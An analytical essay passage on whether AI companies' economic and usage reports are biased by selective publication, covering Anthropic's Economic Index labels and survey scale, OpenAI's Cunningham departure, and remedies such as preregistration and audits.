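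Usage figures are also part of Anthropic's case to investors. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, reports flattering figures from the filing, such as the 11,900 customers spending more than $100,000, along with less flattering ones, such as the average of under $75 a month for Claude Enterprise users who don't write code. Investors can sue over misleading statements or omissions in a US registration statement, so a company has a strong reason to include the less flattering figures. That protection doesn't cover a research report unless the company puts the report's findings in the filing.

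OpenAI uses its customers' logs in its sales material. *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) combines them with a survey of 9,000 workers, and its stated purpose is to help organisations deploy AI more effectively. It concludes that time savings grow as people "consume more intelligence", and that the main obstacle is now organisations' readiness rather than the models. Both conclusions suit OpenAI, which sells AI by the seat and by the token. Both may also be true, but the link between use and time saved could arise because workers whose jobs suit ChatGPT use it more and save more time, even if extra use would not help their colleagues.

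Microsoft sells AI tools and the computing power behind them. Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* reports that OpenAI has said it will pay Microsoft up to $250 billion for cloud services, so Microsoft profits from the growth of ChatGPT as well as of its own products. It would also gain from the spending on computers and connections that its diffusion reports encourage. But some of its choices go against its interest, such as leaving AI built into office software, one of its own main products, out of the adoption figure.

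All three companies also depend on governments and the public. Evidence of job losses could lead to regulation, and evidence of widespread, harmless use could help prevent it.

### Choices that need no false number

Signals, issued by OpenAI's global affairs department, is meant to show who uses AI, where adoption is accelerating and what people use it for. Its questions do not include whether those people end up better off, though the reason may be practical, since usage logs record outcomes poorly. OpenAI also runs the Economic Research Exchange, which gives outside economists access to usage data, and its June 2026 call for proposals listed questions about job displacement, market concentration and who is not benefiting from AI (OpenAI, 2026).

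Labels can mislead too. Anthropic describes its automation and augmentation figures as showing whether people "prefer to collaborate with, or delegate to, Claude", but logs record only what people did, which may differ from what they preferred. "Augmentation" also sounds like good news for workers, even when the person working with Claude is a client who would otherwise have hired a worker. The share filing calls Anthropic's agents "Virtual Collaborators", although the Economic Index would classify handing one of them a whole task as automation.

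Economists used the word "augmentation" long before Anthropic did, so there is no reason to think the company picked it for marketing. But Anthropic may have a growing stake in the share of usage it classifies as augmentation. The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026) reports that Peter McCrory's team is studying whether Anthropic can steer its technology towards augmenting workers. If Anthropic adopts that goal, the augmentation share will become a measure of its own success, and it will still decide which uses count as augmentation.

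A scoring scale can have the same effect as a label. In April 2026, Anthropic published a survey of 81,000 Claude users in which Claude read people's answers and scored their productivity from 1 to 7. A hostile blog post, flyingpenguin's *Anthropic Says Claude Scores Itself Best Claude*, cites a footnote about this scale. The first version produced almost all 6s and 7s, so the researchers redefined 2 as "no change" and 5 as "substantially more productive". This was a sensible way to spread out high scores, but it leaves five points for gains and one for losses, so even the midpoint, 4, indicates a gain. The average also left out the 42% of people whose answers gave no clear indication. If the other 58% averaged 5 and the people left out had seen no change, a score of 2, the average for everyone would be 3.7.

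A publisher has to choose which comparison to put first in a summary. In its September 2025 summary, Anthropic gave API automation its own point, reporting that automation made up 77% of business use there, against about 50% of use on Claude.ai. In the January 2026 summary, Anthropic first reported that augmentation had risen to just over half of Claude.ai conversations, then added that automation "remains dominant" in the API, without giving a percentage. Pooling the Claude.ai and API samples, which had a million records each, would have made automation the majority, at about 60%. Pooling conversations with API calls is questionable, though, so Anthropic had a fair reason not to do it. The September summary is also evidence against a habit of playing automation down.

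The timing of a release can also help a company. ChannelNews' *OpenAI's Business Use Surges Despite Altman's Gloom* reports that OpenAI released strong figures on business use a week after its chief executive, Sam Altman, sent staff a "code red" email about competition from Google. OpenAI can't have surveyed 9,000 workers in a week, but it could have chosen when to publish the results. OpenAI also released its October 2026 Signals data on the same day as Anthropic's share filing. That was probably a coincidence, but outsiders can't tell because OpenAI's launch document promised quarterly updates without naming dates.

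### The Cunningham case

Outsiders can't normally see results that a company withholds, so most evidence about them comes from people who have left. In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on AI's economic harms. Four anonymous sources told the magazine that at least two members of the economic research team had quit over it. One of those who quit was Tom Cunningham, a co-author of the 2025 paper on ChatGPT use, who left that September. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), his farewell message described a tension between rigorous research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI.

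Soon afterwards, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to staff that the company should "build solutions" as well as publish on hard subjects. Kwon argued that because OpenAI puts AI into the world, "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes". A spokesperson told WIRED that OpenAI had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, and that the research covers disruption as well as benefits.

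WIRED saw Kwon's message but relied on sources for Cunningham's. None of the accounts by eWeek, Landymore and Gizmodo identifies a particular finding that OpenAI withheld. The case is therefore good evidence of a conflict inside the team but much weaker evidence that OpenAI suppressed a specific result. Kwon did not tell anyone to suppress one, but if unfavourable findings have to wait for a solution, they will come out later than favourable ones. The spokesperson's reply doesn't rule out selective publication, which can happen even in a growing research programme.

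The reporting line is a more lasting problem. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* says that Chatterji reportedly answered to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, who is known for damage control. A national statistics office that answered to the government's chief spokesman would struggle to convince people that it was independent, however good its staff.

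None of this shows that the 2025 paper was wrong. Its finding that most messages were unrelated to work is awkward for a company that markets its products as productivity tools, though Landymore finds the paper suspiciously glowing. Cunningham, now at METR, still lists the paper among his work.

### What selective release does to the public record

Suppose a company's researchers produce 200 findings, half of them unwelcome to the company. It publishes 90% of the welcome ones and 45% of the unwelcome ones.

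| | Welcome | Unwelcome | Share unwelcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| All findings | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Published | 90 | 45 | 33% |
| Unpublished | 10 | 55 | 85% |

Suppose a company has equal numbers of welcome and unwelcome findings, but publishes 90 of the welcome ones and 45 of the unwelcome ones. Every published number is correct, and the company can point to the 45 unwelcome findings as proof of its openness, but a reader would wrongly conclude that good news is twice as common as bad. In general, the published ratio of unwelcome to welcome findings is the true ratio multiplied by the ratio of their publication rates, here 45/90. Outsiders don't know those rates, so they can't correct for the distortion.

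A publisher's review process can hold back unwelcome findings even if nobody orders a cover-up. Brundage wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* (2024) that so many people reviewed OpenAI's output from so many angles that it had become hard to publish on every topic he cared about. If a paper needs approval from five reviewers, and each independently approves 98% of welcome findings and 85% of unwelcome ones, about 90% of the welcome findings will be released but only 44% of the unwelcome ones, even though each reviewer approves most findings of both kinds.

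The 85% in the table applies only when readers know the company carried out the study. Suppose there are another 800 questions the company never studied, half of which would have had unwelcome answers. Then 455 (53%) of the 865 questions with no published answer would have unwelcome answers. Unless outsiders know which studies took place, the lack of a published answer is therefore very weak evidence of concealment.

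### Evidence on the other side

Companies do publish findings that look bad for them. OpenAI released estimates of how many users show signs of psychosis or suicidal planning, and Wilmers and colleagues reported that junior positions made up a shrinking share of Anthropic's technical hiring.

But a finding that alarms the public may please customers. The study of Anthropic's staff also found that their output rose, which an employer could read as a reason to buy Claude. The 77% automation figure would worry a trade union but might encourage a company that wants to cut costs. Findings that would put off almost any audience are better evidence of candour. Examples include Claude's low rating of its own success on API work, and the study by OpenAI and MIT that linked very heavy chatbot use to loneliness and dependence.

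Anthropic has also released data that critics used against its conclusions, as Strauss did with the country figures and Yin and Ogut did with the occupational ones. Even flyingpenguin's attack relies on Anthropic's footnotes. The blog's claim about Anthropic's motive is much less convincing. Anthropic thanked the economist Anders Humlum in a March 2026 paper but not in the April survey, and the blog infers that the company dropped him because his Danish research found no significant effect on earnings or hours. But that result fits well with the March paper, which found no clear rise in unemployment, and people are left out of acknowledgments for many reasons. OpenAI has since included Humlum in the first group of its Economic Research Exchange.

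Academic partners offer some protection because their reputations depend on the work. OpenAI's 2025 paper had a Harvard co-author, and the Exchange's first group has 14 researchers or teams. Each project gets $25,000, plus $7,500 a month for an assistant. The researchers control design and analysis, but they work under a non-disclosure agreement, share interim findings with OpenAI and publish through a review process it has agreed to. The review is partly meant to ensure "appropriate context", which is a much looser ground than privacy or accuracy because a reviewer who dislikes a finding can nearly always ask for more context.

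### Anthropic's economists and its chief executive

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned of large job losses, while the company's economists have reported little sign of them. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained*, gives a timeline of both positions. In May 2025, Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. In May 2026, he put more emphasis on AI multiplying what workers can do, but a month later he again warned of lasting job losses.

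That July, McCrory wrote that "we don't see significant impact" on the US labour market. Unemployment was 4.2% in June, and it had not risen for workers in jobs that people often automate with Claude relative to other workers. McCrory did not expect AI to noticeably raise unemployment within a year, though he acknowledged that hiring of young people in exposed jobs had softened.

McCrory and Amodei disagree less than this suggests, because McCrory was mostly describing the present, while Amodei's forecast runs to 2030. *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, a model by Anthropic's economists, covers both outcomes. Unemployment stays within its historical range even when AI roughly doubles economic growth, but at the extreme end, knowledge workers' pay and job prospects suffer. Euronews took its headline, *Anthropic says AI could bring both 15% growth and mass unemployment* (2026), from that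 extreme end.

The episode shows that Anthropic let its economists publicly undercut its chief executive's most striking claim, which a company with tight control over its message would not have allowed. It is weaker evidence that the research is free of commercial interest, because Anthropic could gain from both statements. McCrory's finding reassures customers and politicians that AI isn't destroying jobs now. Amodei's warning gives investors reason to think the technology is extremely powerful, and it supports calls for regulation. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to win rules that would favour it.

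Alarming findings can also hurt Anthropic. In its share filing, the company warns of "political backlash" over its position on safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*) and lists Amodei's reputation among the risks to investors (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It is therefore hard to say which labour-market result would have suited Anthropic best, so the result it published reveals little about its motives. A better test of its motives would be whether it published evidence that Claude made its customers less productive.

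### Ways to limit biased release

The remedies work on different choices, and none of them covers all five.

| Remedy | What it would prevent | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed publication dates | Delaying a bad quarter or timing a good one | One-off studies; which figures are in the series |
| Questions registered in advance | Dropping a study unnoticed; changing the measure after seeing the result | Questions nobody registers |
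| Outside control of release | A company veto on unwelcome results | Studies the company runs alone |
| Audits of unpublished work | Hiding a pattern of selective release | Questions nobody studied |

Fixed release dates are the easiest safeguard to adopt. Statistics offices announce theirs well ahead, so everyone would notice if a minister held back bad unemployment figures until after an election. OpenAI and Microsoft already aim for quarterly releases, so they would only have to announce the exact dates and which figures they will publish. Anthropic publishes irregularly and would have to change more, although daily sampling makes it much easier to produce a regular series of core figures.

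Registration means publishing the question, the data and the main measure before running the analysis, as medical researchers do for clinical trials. In the example above, a register would list all 200 studies, so readers could see that 65 were missing and work out that between 22.5% and 55% of all the findings were unwelcome, depending on what those 65 showed. That range is wide, but it includes the true figure of 50%, while readers with only the published studies would calculate 33%. A company could get around the register by looking at the data first and registering only the studies it liked, so someone would have to check the registration dates against the company's query logs.

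Outside control would address the veto most directly. A company could have, say, 30 days to remove private information. The researchers could then publish without its agreement. Anthropic's pilot came fairly close, since it limited the grounds for review. But researchers who hope for access to the next dataset may soften their conclusions without being asked, so a body other than the company should choose who gets access.

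Auditors could check for selective release by drawing 20 of the 65 unpublished findings at random. They would expect about 17 to be unwelcome if the publisher was selecting what to release. Without selection they would expect about 10, and would find 17 or more only about once in 800 tries. Agreeing on what counts as unwelcome would be harder, since customers, investors and unions would define it differently. Auditors would need to settle on a definition before they saw the results.

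A legal duty to disclose would go further than any of these. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the filing says little about risks to the public, and proposes a second prospectus to cover them. If that prospectus had to include what a company's logs show about harm, the company could be penalized for leaving out a serious finding, as it can be when an omission misleads shareholders. The law would have to define harm narrowly enough to enforce. It would also have to specify what companies must measure, or they could avoid the duty by not looking for harm.
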